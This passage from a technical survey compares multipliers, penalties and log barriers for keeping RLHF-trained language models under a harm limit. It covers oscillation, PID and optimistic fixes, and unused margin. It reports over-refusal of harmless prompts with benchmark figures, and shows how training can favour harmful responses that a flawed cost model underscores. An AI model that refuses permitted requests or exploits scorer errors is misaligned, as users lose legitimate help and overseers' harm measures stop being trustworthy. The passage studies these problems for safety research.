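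The guarantee also assumes that the human judges' votes follow a known formula, which links the share of judges who approve a response to its underlying harmlessness score. A minor flaw that every judge notices would then count as worse than a serious one that half of them miss. Replacing the cost model with people removes one source of error, but the guarantee still depends on how well the formula describes their votes.

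Chen and colleagues also prove that the final model is close to optimal, provided the policy keeps exploring a wide enough range of responses. Ni and Kamgarpour show that softmax policies, the type language models use, violate this condition as they become nearly deterministic. The safety theorem does not depend on this condition.

#### The price in human judgements

The number of judgements needed to get within ε of the best reward grows roughly as 1/ε⁸ + D⁵/ε⁷, where D is the number of parameters being trained. Chen and colleagues emphasise that the leading term, 1/ε⁸, doesn't depend on D. But, again ignoring constants, that term is the larger one only when ε is below 1/D⁵, which is about 0.00003 for eight parameters. At any realistic accuracy, D matters a great deal, and doubling it multiplies the second term by 32.

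No model crossed the limit in their language-model test, but the test trained only eight parameters and used about half a million simulated judgements per step. Collecting that many judgements from people would be impractical, even to train a small adapter.

### What the two barriers promise

L3Ms and ZO-LBPG both set the weight on cost at μ/m inside the safe region, but they offer developers very different things:

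| | L3Ms | ZO-LBPG |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Any | Must already be safe |
| Models during training | May break the limit | All safe, with high probability |
| Final model | Expected to meet the limit, without a guarantee | Safe and near-optimal, under the assumptions |
| Protection against crossing the limit | A large penalty afterwards | A cap on each step beforehand |
| Largest language-model test | All of a 7-billion-parameter model | Eight parameters added to a 3-billion-parameter model |

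If developers train a model privately and test it before release, a temporary violation during training does little direct harm, and the relaxed barrier is more practical. Safe exploration matters more when a model keeps learning from conversations with real users, because they would receive responses from every intermediate version.

One compromise would keep the strict barrier and the half-margin rule but calculate gradients from a cost model's scores, much as ordinary RLHF does. Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm works this way in general reinforcement learning, and the number of samples it needs does not grow directly with the number of parameters. It would still need a safe start and a known bound on how quickly scores can change. Its proof also assumes the scores are correct apart from random noise, so with a learned cost model the guarantee would apply to the scores and not to what people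 consider harmful.

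## Why training oscillates around the limit

A barrier's weight on cost depends only on the model's current margin, while a learned multiplier depends on every margin since training began. Call the expected cost minus the threshold the violation, which is negative when the model is within the limit. Under the simple update rule that Han used, and ignoring the floor at zero,

λ = starting value + α · (sum of all violations so far)

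where α is the step size. This memory makes λ lag behind the model. When the model first breaks the limit, λ takes many steps to grow large enough to outweigh the reward. When the cost comes back down to the limit, λ is at its highest, so training keeps pushing the cost down. λ then falls for as long as the model is safer than it needs to be, and it is at its lowest when the cost climbs back to the limit. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cycle of too little penalty followed by severe overshooting. Safe RLHF adds a little more delay, because it updates λ from a moving average of the cost.

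### A spiral away from the solution

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bilinear game, in which one player raises a product and the other lowers it. In one dimension, the product is σ·x·y, where σ is a positive constant. One player changes x to increase it, the other changes y to reduce it, and the solution is x = y = 0. The Lagrangian contains a similar product, λ · m. If both players move at once with step size α, the updates are

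x_new = x + ασ·y

y_new = y − ασ·x

The eigenvalues of this update are 1 ± iασ. Their imaginary part makes each step rotate the point (x, y) around the solution. Each step also multiplies the distance from the solution by the eigenvalues' magnitude, √(1 + α²σ²). This is greater than 1 for any step size, so the point spirals outwards, though more slowly with smaller steps. With ασ = 0.1, the distance grows by 0.5% per step and doubles in about 140 steps.

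Real training is usually less extreme. Many implementations alternate, updating λ first and then using the new λ to update the model, or the other way round. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) note in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* that alternating gives stronger convergence guarantees without extra computation. In the bilinear game, alternating gives the eigenvalues magnitude 1 as long as ασ is below 2, so the point circles the solution without spiralling outwards.

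In RLHF, the KL penalty also helps damp the oscillation, because it adds some curvature to the objective. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, show that training with a multiplier follows the equation for a weight on a spring. The violation corresponds to the stretch of the spring, and the curvature of the objective provides the friction. The bilinear game has no curvature, so it has no friction to damp the oscillation.

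### Thirty steps of the two-answer example

A small KL penalty may not be enough. Li and colleagues built the two-answer example to show this, with a KL weight of 0.05 and a step size of 0.6 for both the model and λ. Each step changes the log-odds of the harmful answer A, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 0.6 times the slope of J − λ · E[c]. It changes λ by 0.6 · (p − 0.3), but never takes it below zero. If training starts from the reference model with λ = 0 and updates both at once, it goes as follows:

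| Step | Probability of answer A (limit 0.3) | λ (right value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 1.09 |
| 9 | 0.65 | 1.98 |
| 12 | 0.18 | 2.32 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 1.97 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 1.12 |
| 25 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 0.34 | 0 |

λ reaches its right value around step 6, but by then the model gives the harmful answer 82% of the time. Because p is still above 0.3, λ keeps rising and peaks at 2.32 just as the model becomes safe. The high multiplier then drives p below 1%. λ falls slowly, by at most 0.18 per step, and reaches zero at step 27. Three steps later the model is over the limit again with no penalty. It is almost exactly where it started, so the cycle repeats.

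### Safe on average, unsafe at the end

The average value of p over the first 30 models in this run (steps 0 to 29) is 0.28, which is within the limit. However, 11 of the 30 models exceed the limit, most of them by a wide margin.

This is typical of what theory guarantees for the Lagrangian method. Every update adds α times the violation to λ, and the floor at zero can only make λ larger. The violations over T steps therefore add up to at most (λ_T − λ₀) / α, where λ₀ and λ_T are the first and last multipliers. Dividing by T gives

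average violation ≤ (λ_T − λ₀) / (α · T)

If λ never exceeds 2.4 in the example, the average violation over 1,000 steps is at most 0.004, however widely the individual models swing around the limit. Training can therefore converge on average even if the oscillation never stops.

Developers can't easily use the average. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, explain that the guarantee applies to a mixture of all the intermediate models. To deploy the mixture, developers would have to store every model and pick one at random each time. That takes a lot of memory, and any single model might still violate the constraint badly. In the example, anyone who drew the model from step 6 would get the harmful answer 82% of the time.

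Developers deploy one model, usually the last iterate. If training oscillates, the safety of that model depends on when training stops. In a small test in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), the plain method's final policy violated the constraint because of oscillation.

### A barrier and a multiplier on the same tasks

Chen and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing ZO-LBPG, their log-barrier algorithm, with a primal-dual method, which updates the model and a multiplier together. The primal-dual method comes from *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026). Like ZO-LBPG, it estimates gradients by asking people to compare responses from slightly altered models. Its theorem bounds only the violation averaged over training.

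In the synthetic task, a policy chose among three actions in six situations, under three constraints. Chen and colleagues ran 2,000 steps with ten random seeds, once with low feedback noise and once with high. In the language-model task, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 300 steps with three seeds.

| | Synthetic, low noise | Synthetic, high noise | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: models that broke a constraint | 66.6% | 68.9% | 43.5% |
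| Baseline: worst margin | −0.118 | −0.179 | −0.51 |
| Barrier: models that broke a constraint | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Barrier: worst margin | 0.081 | 0.127 | 0.025 |

The baseline's average margin was close to zero in the second half of the synthetic runs, as its theorem guarantees. A less noisy gradient estimator lowered the low-noise violation figure only from 66.6% to 64.1%, so noisy gradients were not the main cause of the violations. Chen and colleagues attribute the violations to oscillation in the multipliers.

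The percentages overstate the problem, because the best safe policy in the synthetic task lies exactly on all three constraint boundaries. A method that settled there and then jittered slightly would break a given constraint about half the time, and at least one of the three about seven times in eight if the jitters were independent. The size of the violations is more informative. In the synthetic task, the worst were only 4% and 6% of the threshold of 3. The violations on Qwen were more serious. The worst exceeded the limit by about ten times the standard error of the measurement, and 31.3% of the baseline's models exceeded it by more than two standard errors.

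The Qwen experiment also differed greatly from ordinary RLHF. Chen and colleagues trained only eight parameters and set them up so that gains in helpfulness initially reduced the safety margin. They simulated the judges with a formula that turned scores from the Safe RLHF team's reward and cost models into 256 votes per question.

Some choices probably made the baseline oscillate more. The objective had no KL penalty to damp the oscillation, and λ started at zero, so training began with no penalty on cost. For the synthetic task, Chen and colleagues tried four pairs of step sizes. Depending on the pair, 33% to 83% of models broke a constraint. They chose the pair whose average margin was closest to zero. That is the fairest test of the baseline's theorem, but another pair may have produced fewer violations. They also used the plain multiplier update, without any of the remedies other researchers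 have proposed.

The experiment therefore shows that a plain multiplier can oscillate when training a language model, but not how large the swings would be in a typical project. In two larger runs, Han's with a 10% limit and the one in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, λ rose and then fell, but neither run was long enough to show whether λ would have kept oscillating.

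### PID control

Control engineers would recognise the plain multiplier rule as integral control, which reacts to the sum of past errors. Stooke and colleagues point out that a lag of a quarter of a cycle between the cost and λ, as in the two-answer example, is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. The standard remedy is a PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller, which also reacts to the current error and to how fast it is changing. Their rule is

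λ = K_P · violation + K_I · sum of violations + K_D · latest rise in cost

with a floor of zero under both λ and the running sum. The coefficients K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term. K_I does the job of the step size α, and setting the other two to zero gives the plain method.

The proportional term adds weight as soon as the model breaks the limit and removes that weight as soon as the model is back within the limit. In the spring equation, this term adds friction. The derivative term ignores falls in cost but adds weight whenever the cost rises, even if the model is still within the limit, so it can act before a violation.

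In the two-answer example, the effect of the proportional term can be calculated for small swings around the solution, keeping K_I at 0.6:

| K_P | Change in the size of the swings per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Grow by 2% |
| 0.6 | Shrink by 1% |
| 3 | Shrink by 27% |
| 8 | Grow by 4% |

So a moderate proportional term stabilises training, but an excessive one makes λ overreact to each change.

Stooke and colleagues tested the method with PPO on Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots move towards goals while avoiding hazards. In most environments, the plain method oscillated, or overshot the limit and settled slowly. Adding a proportional term reduced total violations in all four environments they studied in detail, over a wide range of K_I. Raising K_I alone also made the oscillations smaller, but it made λ jump between extremes, and the robots earned less reward.

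In *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) found that a controller with only the proportional and integral terms reliably stabilised the multiplier, while momentum did not. Momentum adds to the delay because it carries past updates forward, so Moskovitz and colleagues used little of it.

Theory also supports this two-term controller. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that it is closely equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a squared penalty to the usual multiplier term. The effective weight on cost becomes λ plus a constant times the current violation, or zero if that sum is negative, so it responds to a violation at once. Their result guarantees convergence when training starts close enough to a solution. However, the equivalence assumes one gradient step on the model per multiplier update,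 and PPO often takes several steps on each batch, so the guarantee doesn't transfer directly to Safe RLHF.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, still saw oscillation after adding PID control. They solved this by replacing the running sum of violations with a weighted average that gives older violations less influence. *LOCU* (2026) reports that PID control with several constraints was stable only in a narrow range of settings. That could be a problem for developers who limit both harmful responses and refusals of harmless requests.

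### Optimistic updates

Li and colleagues use a related remedy called an optimistic update, which uses a forecast of the next violation. The forecast is 2g − g_prev, where g is the latest violation and g_prev is the one before. This assumes that the next change will equal the last one.

At step 11 of the two-answer example, the probability of the harmful answer has just fallen from 0.50 to 0.32, so the violation has fallen from 0.20 to 0.02. The plain rule still raises λ slightly, because the model is over the limit. The optimistic rule uses a forecast violation of about −0.15 and lowers λ by 0.09. In this simple form, the optimistic rule is the same as a controller with K_P equal to K_I.

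The full algorithm forecasts the model as well as the multiplier. Each step has four parts:

1. Make a provisional update to the model, using the previous provisional λ.
2. Make a provisional update to λ, using the previous provisional model.
3. Go back to the actual model and update it, using the new provisional λ.
4. Go back to the actual λ and update it, using the new provisional model.

Li and colleagues prove that the last iterate converges if the optimisation ranges over all probability distributions. They measure error as the KL divergence between the best safe model and the current one, plus the squared error in λ, and their bound on this error shrinks by a constant factor at every step. They assume Slater's condition, bounded scores and a reference model that gives every possible response at least some minimum probability.

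For a neural network, they prove only that the last iterate approaches a neighbourhood of the solution. The neighbourhood's size depends on the errors in each update and on that minimum probability, which is extremely small for long responses. A deployed model could therefore end up slightly over the limit.

They then tested the idea on a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, with the Safe RLHF team's reward and cost models. They chose large step sizes to make the plain method unstable, including 0.5 for λ, at least 12 times what Dai and colleagues used in Safe RLHF. With these step sizes, the optimistic version met the safety constraint with competitive rewards, while the plain version ended up less safe. The optimistic model also scored better on both reward and safety after training, according to the same reward and cost models.

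The experiment is useful evidence that optimism makes training more tolerant of badly chosen step sizes, but it doesn't show a benefit at the step sizes developers would normally choose. It also used a simpler algorithm than the theorem covers, with ordinary PPO for the model and the forecast applied only to ln λ.

Lu and colleagues also prove last-iterate guarantees, with a different method. Their algorithm shrinks λ slightly before each update, so that old violations gradually lose influence, and adds a bonus for keeping the policy random. The number of policy updates needed to get within ε of the best safe policy grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5. The proof covers small decision problems and a simple class of policies, but not neural networks.

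### Slower multipliers and safe checkpoints

Developers who want to keep the plain rule can update λ more slowly. In the two-answer example, small swings die out if the step size for λ is below about 0.24, which is the KL weight divided by p(1 − p). A stronger KL penalty would raise this threshold. Alternating the updates also shrinks small swings in this example, by about 1.5% per step even with both step sizes at 0.6.

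A multiplier that changes slowly can leave the model over the limit for longer early in training. With a step size of 0.01 and a starting value of zero, λ would need at least 143 steps to reach 1, and the model would be over the limit the whole time. Stooke and colleagues make the same objection to convergence proofs that require λ to change more slowly than the policy. Huang and colleagues' one-shot calculation can provide a good starting value, which mostly removes the problem. Developers can also keep the calculated λ fixed, which rules out this kind of oscillation.

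Another option is to accept the oscillation, save models regularly and deploy the best one that meets the limit. This could have worked in Chen and colleagues' Qwen experiment, where the baseline's safe models were on average more helpful than the barrier's final ones. It works less well when the swings are large. In the two-answer run, few of the 30 models were just inside the limit, and half were much safer than it requires, giving the harmful answer less than 10% of the time.

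The developers would also have to test the chosen model again on new prompts, because the most helpful of many models that appear to meet the limit may well be one whose harmfulness was underestimated by chance. Choosing a checkpoint also doesn't protect people who use the model during training.

### How penalties and barriers become unstable

Fixed penalties and barriers have no multiplier, so they avoid the slow cycle that a lagging multiplier causes. Large steps can still make training jump back and forth across the limit.

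The rectified penalty on average cost switches on and off at the limit because Pandit and colleagues apply the cost update at full weight when average cost is above the limit and skip it when average cost is below. In the two-answer example with w = 2 and a step size of 0.6, the model ends up alternating between p = 0.24 and p = 0.37. A step size of 0.06 narrows the range to 0.294 to 0.306, so the jumps shrink in proportion to the step size.

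The oscillations also grow with the weight. With w = 20, the weight that Pandit and colleagues chose, a single step from p = 0.44 lowers p to about 0.00001. It then takes 15 steps for p to rise above the limit again, where the penalty pushes it back down. PPO's cap on the size of each update would reduce such a jump in real training, but a large weight still makes each correction more abrupt. Noise causes further switching because training estimates the average cost from a batch, and a model close to the limit can appear safe in one batch and unsafe in the next.

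A barrier's weight changes smoothly, but very steeply when μ is small. The weight is μ/m, where m is the margin, so a small drop in the margin raises the weight by about μ/m² times the drop. In the two-answer example, the margin at the solution is close to μ, which makes this factor about 1/μ. The largest stable step therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to μ, from about 0.1 at μ = 0.01 to about 0.01 at μ = 0.001. With larger steps, each correction overshoots by more than the one before, and the model may jump over the boundary. ZO-LBPG's cap on each step prevents such jumps, and gradient clipping in L3Ms limits their size.

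## Which method is too cautious

Developers can guard against oscillation by keeping a model well below the limit, but the extra safety may make it less helpful. Researchers who call a method "over-conservative" can mean either unused margin or over-refusal. A model with unused margin is safer than the constraint requires and less helpful as a result. A model that over-refuses turns down harmless requests, often because they contain alarming words. Dhillon and colleagues give the example of models that refuse to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Unix process.

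Unused margin, the distance from the limit at which training ends, depends mainly on the optimiser. Users notice refusals but can't see this margin.

### Why neither problem implies the other

Suppose half of the training prompts are harmful requests and half are harmless. A harmful answer has a cost of 5, a refusal has a cost of −5, and a useful answer to a harmless request has a cost of −1. The limit on average cost is zero. Two extreme models would compare as follows:

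| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Average cost | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | Answers all | Refuses all | 0 | 0 |
| Model Y | Refuses all | Answers all | −3 | 3 |

Model X refuses every harmless request but has no unused margin, because those refusals offset its harmful answers in the average. This is an extreme case of safety compensation. Model Y has an unused margin of 3 and never refuses a harmless request. The margin lowers its measured helpfulness because a reward model trained only on helpfulness tends to score a full answer to a harmful request above a refusal. Most developers would still prefer Model Y, so unused margin isn't always a fault in practice.

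The usual measurements also detect only one problem at a time. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) sets a minimum for helpfulness and reports how far models fall short of it. A model at the minimum and one far above it both score zero, so this measure can't show unused margin.

Tests of over-refusal don't involve the training limit. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) notes that XSTest may be getting too easy for the best models. OR-Bench is a larger benchmark of the same kind. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) links refusals of such safe prompts to overgeneralisation from their wording or meaning.

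These prompts are deliberately difficult, so refusal rates on them are much higher than users would normally see. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) measured refusals on 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Three open-weight models refused 2.3% to 4.3% of them, and some of the refused prompts may have been harmful.

In theory, a Lagrange multiplier that has converged to the right value leaves no unused margin when the limit binds, and neither does a rectified penalty on the average cost if its weight is large enough. A linear penalty leaves some margin if its weight is too high, and a barrier always does. Experiments have not consistently matched this ranking.

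### Safe RLHF against seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues compared their adaptive multiplier with a linear penalty at seven fixed weights. GPT-4 judged each trained model's responses against those of Alpaca-7B, the starting model, on helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Fixed weight on cost | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.5 | Favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness |
| 1 and 2 | More balanced, but with smaller improvements than Safe RLHF |
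| 5, 10 and 100 | Favoured harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness |

They explain the result with a plot of λ and the moving average of cost during the first round of training, when the limit was zero. Once the model met the limit, λ fell.

The sweep is good evidence that a heavy linear penalty gives up too much helpfulness, but it doesn't show that a multiplier is better than every fixed penalty. It went from a weight of 1 to 2 and then to 5, so it may have missed the best weight, and it didn't include a rectified penalty.

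The KL penalty may also have differed. The fixed-weight runs use reward minus the weight times cost, without dividing by 1 + λ. If those runs kept the usual KL weight of 0.1, then at a cost weight of 100 the KL penalty would have been about 50 times weaker, relative to the combined score, than in Safe RLHF with λ at 100. The models with the largest cost weights could then have drifted much further from the reference model, which might account for some of their lost helpfulness.

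Safe RLHF can itself end with an average cost far below the limit. In Peng and colleagues' comparison, the released Safe RLHF model had an average cost of −12.50, well below even the strictest limit that Dai and colleagues used, −3. The model lost reward, but Peng and colleagues' own method, RePO, gained reward while reaching an even lower average cost. Very low cost therefore doesn't have to reduce helpfulness, and it is unclear how much of Safe RLHF's lost reward came from being so far below the limit.

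### When a heavier penalty stops helping

In a more recent sweep, *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) penalises individual responses by subtracting a constant C from the reward of every response that annotators labelled unsafe. The paper derives a family of training losses from this objective, including the one used in SafeDPO.

Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, with eight values of C between 5 and 50. With small values, the model stayed helpful but became only slightly more harmless. The best balance was at C = 30. At 40 and above, the model lost reward without becoming more harmless, which they interpret as avoiding risky responses too much.

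This decline is probably a training problem. In theory, raising C can only make the best model for the objective less likely to give unsafe responses. But Nguyen and colleagues also point out that a large C makes some gradients extremely large and others close to zero. SafeDPO partly avoids this by swapping winners and losers, which has much the same effect as a very large penalty without putting a large number into the loss.

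Pandit and colleagues' rectified penalty also made many responses much less helpful at a weight of 30. A fixed penalty can therefore be too cautious in practice, even when a larger weight should not change the solution. Neither sweep measured refusals of harmless requests, so the lost helpfulness could also have come from vaguer or less complete answers.

### The barrier beats learned multipliers in L3Ms

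The most direct test of unused margin comes from Dhillon and colleagues. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on UltraChat, the same conversations as in their length experiment, while requiring minimum average scores from learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. For three pairs of minimums, they trained one model with learned multipliers and another with their relaxed log barrier:

| Minimum helpfulness | Minimum harmlessness | Loss with multipliers | Loss with barrier |
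|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.822 | 0.818 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.822 | 0.814 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.825 | 0.820 |

Without any minimums, the loss on the example answers was 0.805. Dhillon and colleagues call this loss perplexity, but it is the average negative log-probability per token. Perplexity normally means the exponential of that average.

The barrier and multiplier methods both met the minimums. The multiplier method overshot them and had a higher loss in all three cases, which is consistent with it being too cautious. Dhillon and colleagues attribute the difference to the barrier's weights, which don't have to be learned.

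The gaps in loss are small, between 0.004 and 0.008, or less than 1% when converted to ordinary perplexity. They are larger relative to the total increase in loss from meeting the minimums, which was 0.017 to 0.020 with multipliers and 0.009 to 0.015 with the barrier. The barrier therefore made this increase 24% to 47% smaller.

It is hard to tell whether gaps this small would appear again if the models were retrained. Each loss has a reported standard deviation of 0.3, far larger than any of the gaps, but that probably reflects how some test conversations are easier to predict than others. With about 1,700 test conversations, the standard error of each average would then be about 0.007, similar to the gaps.

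Comparing the two models conversation by conversation could give a more precise answer, because both face the same easy and hard examples. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much the results vary between runs. Dhillon and colleagues report neither. In their experiment on response length, they describe differences of up to 0.02 standard deviations, or 0.006, as "little to no degradation". Two of the barrier's three advantages are smaller than that.

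The result also depends on how well they ran the rival method. They wrote their own version, without the KL penalty that Safe RLHF uses. It was very sensitive to the learning rate, so the multipliers might have overshot less with a different one. The stopping point could matter too, because a multiplier that is still falling when training ends leaves the model safer than it needs to be. The experiment therefore supports the claim that learned multipliers can leave unused margin, but it is weak evidence that they usually do.

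### The multiplier beats the barrier in ZO-LBPG's tests

Chen and colleagues found the opposite when they compared their strict barrier, ZO-LBPG, with a plain multiplier on Qwen2.5-3B. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 5, the model started at 2.39. Over the last 100 of 300 training steps, it averaged 2.74 with the barrier and 2.94 with the multiplier.

Part of the multiplier's lead came from models that broke the limit. But its safe models still averaged 2.86, so the barrier achieved only about three quarters of their gain in helpfulness. The gap of 0.12 is large compared with the reported variation between seeds, 0.01 for the barrier and 0.04 for the multiplier. Errors in measuring the margin may have made some of the multiplier's unsafe models appear safe, which would make this comparison slightly too favourable to the multiplier.

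The difference was larger in the synthetic task, where Chen and colleagues could calculate the best safe reward exactly. It was 5.31, compared with 3.87 for the starting policy. These are the distances from the best safe reward after 2,000 steps:

| | Barrier | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Low feedback noise | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| High feedback noise | 0.93 | 0.18 |

The barrier term accounts for at most 0.15 of the 0.58 loss. In a concave problem, the solution with a barrier falls short of the optimum by at most μ times the number of constraints. This task is concave when written in terms of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, and it has three constraints with μ = 0.05. The rest of the loss, at least 0.43, must come from elsewhere, mainly ZO-LBPG's short steps and its allowances for error.

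Two further tests support this explanation. Doubling the number of comparisons used to estimate each gradient reduced the loss from 0.58 to 0.48, with no violations. Sampling the two responses in each comparison independently made the estimates noisier and raised the loss to 0.65. More uncertainty forces the algorithm to take shorter steps, so it makes less progress in the same number of steps. The algorithm also never met its stopping rule, which suggests it was still some way from the barrier's solution.

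### How both results can be true

L3Ms and ZO-LBPG use the barrier differently. L3Ms shrinks μ almost to zero, so the barrier's solution is very close to the limit. It also makes no allowance for errors in the measured margin and doesn't shorten its steps to keep the model safe.

ZO-LBPG kept μ at 0.05 throughout, but its allowance for error in the measured margin mattered more. In the Qwen experiment, the margin had a standard error of about 0.05, and the algorithm subtracted 2.86 standard errors, or about 0.14. The model's margin fell from 0.89 to about 0.17, which left 0.03 after the subtraction, so the weight on cost was about 0.05/0.03, or 1.7. Without the allowance, the weight would not have reached 1.7 until the margin itself fell to 0.03.

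Most of the remaining margin was therefore a buffer against measurement error. This buffer counts as unused if developers care only about the final model, but it helps keep the intermediate models safe. Developers could shrink it by judging more responses, but halving it would take about four times as many, or roughly 4,000 per step instead of 1,024.

The multiplier runs also differed in how much safety margin they left. Dhillon and colleagues' models ended up safer than required, while Chen and colleagues' runs oscillated around the limit and, in the synthetic task, left almost no unused margin on average. A lagging multiplier can produce either result, depending on its settings and when training stops.

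The two experiments also measured different kinds of performance loss. Dhillon and colleagues measured how well models predicted example answers, whereas Chen and colleagues measured helpfulness scores. Together, their results are consistent with a barrier that can end close to the limit if μ shrinks but becomes cautious when developers require every model during training to be safe.

### Over-refusal in trained models

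None of these comparisons shows which optimiser causes more over-refusal. Dhillon et al. and Chen et al. relied on average scores, and Dai et al. built their evaluation set mainly to test safety. Pandit et al.'s tests don't show this either, because they used jailbreak prompts, which a model is usually right to refuse.

*SafeDPO*, by Kim, Kim and colleagues, describes its model's near-perfect safety as coming "at the cost of conservativeness". The developers tested the model on XSTest, and it refused 12.4% of the safe prompts, according to a third-party summary by Papernotes. SafeDPO sets no numerical limit on expected cost, so its over-refusal can't result from pushing cost too far below a limit.

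Han's experiment with two limits is a more controlled comparison. The runs with and without multipliers used the same starting model and basic algorithm, so adding the constraints explains why refusals of harmless but risky-looking prompts rose from 1.3% to 4.0%. However, Han didn't compare the multipliers with a barrier, and one of the two limits directly restricted refusals, so models trained with methods that constrain only harm might refuse more often.

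Studies of ordinary safety training suggest that the data strongly affect how often a model refuses harmless prompts. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO on safety preferences raised the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused from about 8% to 19%. The share reached as much as 48% when the researchers instead selected the preference data with standard sampling methods. The training method was DPO in both cases, so the difference came from the data.

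*UpSafe°C* (2025) found a similar increase on OR-Bench's hardest harmless prompts, where supervised training on safety examples raised full refusals from 26.2% to 39.9%. The paper's own method produced full refusals on 30.1% of prompts and partial refusals on another 9.7%, compared with 1.0% partial refusals for supervised training. Counting only full refusals would therefore make the paper's method look less cautious than it was.

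Changing the harmless examples can also reduce over-refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) takes innocent phrases from harmful training prompts and uses them to write harmless prompts. In one test, Llama 2 refused far fewer harmless requests after training with 248 of these examples than after training with about 22,000 ordinary instruction examples, and it still became safer. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) also focuses on the data, choosing preferred responses that are natural and helpful as well as safe, so that training doesn't simply reward stock refusals.

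The training objective can matter as well. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares versions of DPO that weight training examples differently. These are its results on XSTest:

| Version | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 99.0% | 41.2% |
| Linear weighting | 97.0% | 53.5% |
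| Alternative weighting | 91.0% | 55.6% |

Linear weighting gained 12 percentage points on safe prompts and lost only 2 on unsafe ones. The alternative weighting gained another 2 points on safe prompts but lost 6 more on unsafe ones. These models learned which instructions to prioritize, not how to stay under a limit on harm, so the results can't be used to rank penalties, multipliers and barriers. But they show that changing the objective can substantially affect over-refusal.

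To isolate the effect of how the limit is enforced, researchers would have to train the same starting model with the same prompts, reward model, cost model and limit, changing only the enforcement method. They would then compare refusals of harmless requests at similar rates of harmful responses, because a method can appear less cautious simply by allowing more harm. None of these experiments compares a penalty, a multiplier and a barrier in this way.

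Developers can address over-refusal without settling that question. As Han did, they can set a separate limit on refusals of harmless requests, and any of the three methods can enforce it. This limit would rule out Model X, which currently meets the harmlessness constraint partly by refusing harmless requests. It would require a scorer that can tell a refusal from an answer and a harmless request from a harmful one.

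## How errors in the cost model act near the boundary

A limit on harm works only if the cost model detects harm, just as a limit on refusals works only if the scorer detects refusals. During training, developers estimate the expected cost by averaging the cost model's scores over a batch of responses. Because a batch is only a small sample of what the model might write, the estimate is too high in some batches and too low in others. Larger batches reduce this sampling noise, but they don't reduce systematic error from the cost model itself, which may score certain responses too low every time.

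Sampling noise alone can exceed the gap between a model's average cost and the limit. The constrained DPO model that Liu, Zheng and Sun trained with λ = 0.4 had an average cost of −0.58 against a limit of zero, but the standard deviation across responses was 16.70. The average of 128 such responses has a standard error of about 1.5, so roughly a third of batches would have an average cost above zero even though the model met the limit.

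### Systematic error moves the limit

Suppose the cost model scores every response 0.1 too low. Keeping the average score at or below d then allows a true expected cost of up to d + 0.1. In the two-answer example, the highest safe probability of the harmful answer A is 0.3, but all three methods would now allow about 0.1 more:

| Method | Probability of A, correct scores | Probability of A, scores 0.1 too low |
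|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Rectified penalty, w = 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Log barrier, μ = 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.39 |

Calculating λ in advance doesn't correct for errors in the cost model. In the formula from Chittepu and colleagues, the slope of the dual function is the threshold minus the expected cost, so adding a constant to every cost score has the same effect as lowering the threshold by that constant.

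An optimiser cannot detect the error from the scores, because training uses only the prompts, the responses and their scores. The same scores produce the same training run whether they are correct or 0.1 too low. A linear penalty is unaffected by a constant error, but only because it enforces no limit. Huang and colleagues' one-shot method is also unaffected, because it requires an improvement over the reference model and the constant cancels from the difference.

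Errors that affect only some responses can cause more harm, because training favours harmful responses whose cost the model underestimates. Suppose the reference model also gives a reworded version of answer A one time in a million. The reworded answer has the same reward (1) and true cost (0.7), but the cost model gives it the harmless answer's score of −0.3. The best model under the constraint would give the reworded answer about 70% of the time and the original 30% of the time. Its average score from the cost model would be exactly zero, but its true expected cost would be about 0.7. This result is extreme because the example uses a very small KL weight. A larger weight would weaken the incentive but not remove it.

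Choosing among finished responses has the same weakness. Pandit and colleagues, who use a rectified penalty to pick the best of several candidates, note that more candidates may not help when the scorers are imperfect. In one test, their cost model missed 8 of 534 unsafe responses, or 1.5%. If misses were independent, the model would pass at least one of ten unsafe candidates about 14% of the time, and at least one of 100 about 78% of the time.

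### Sampling noise in each method

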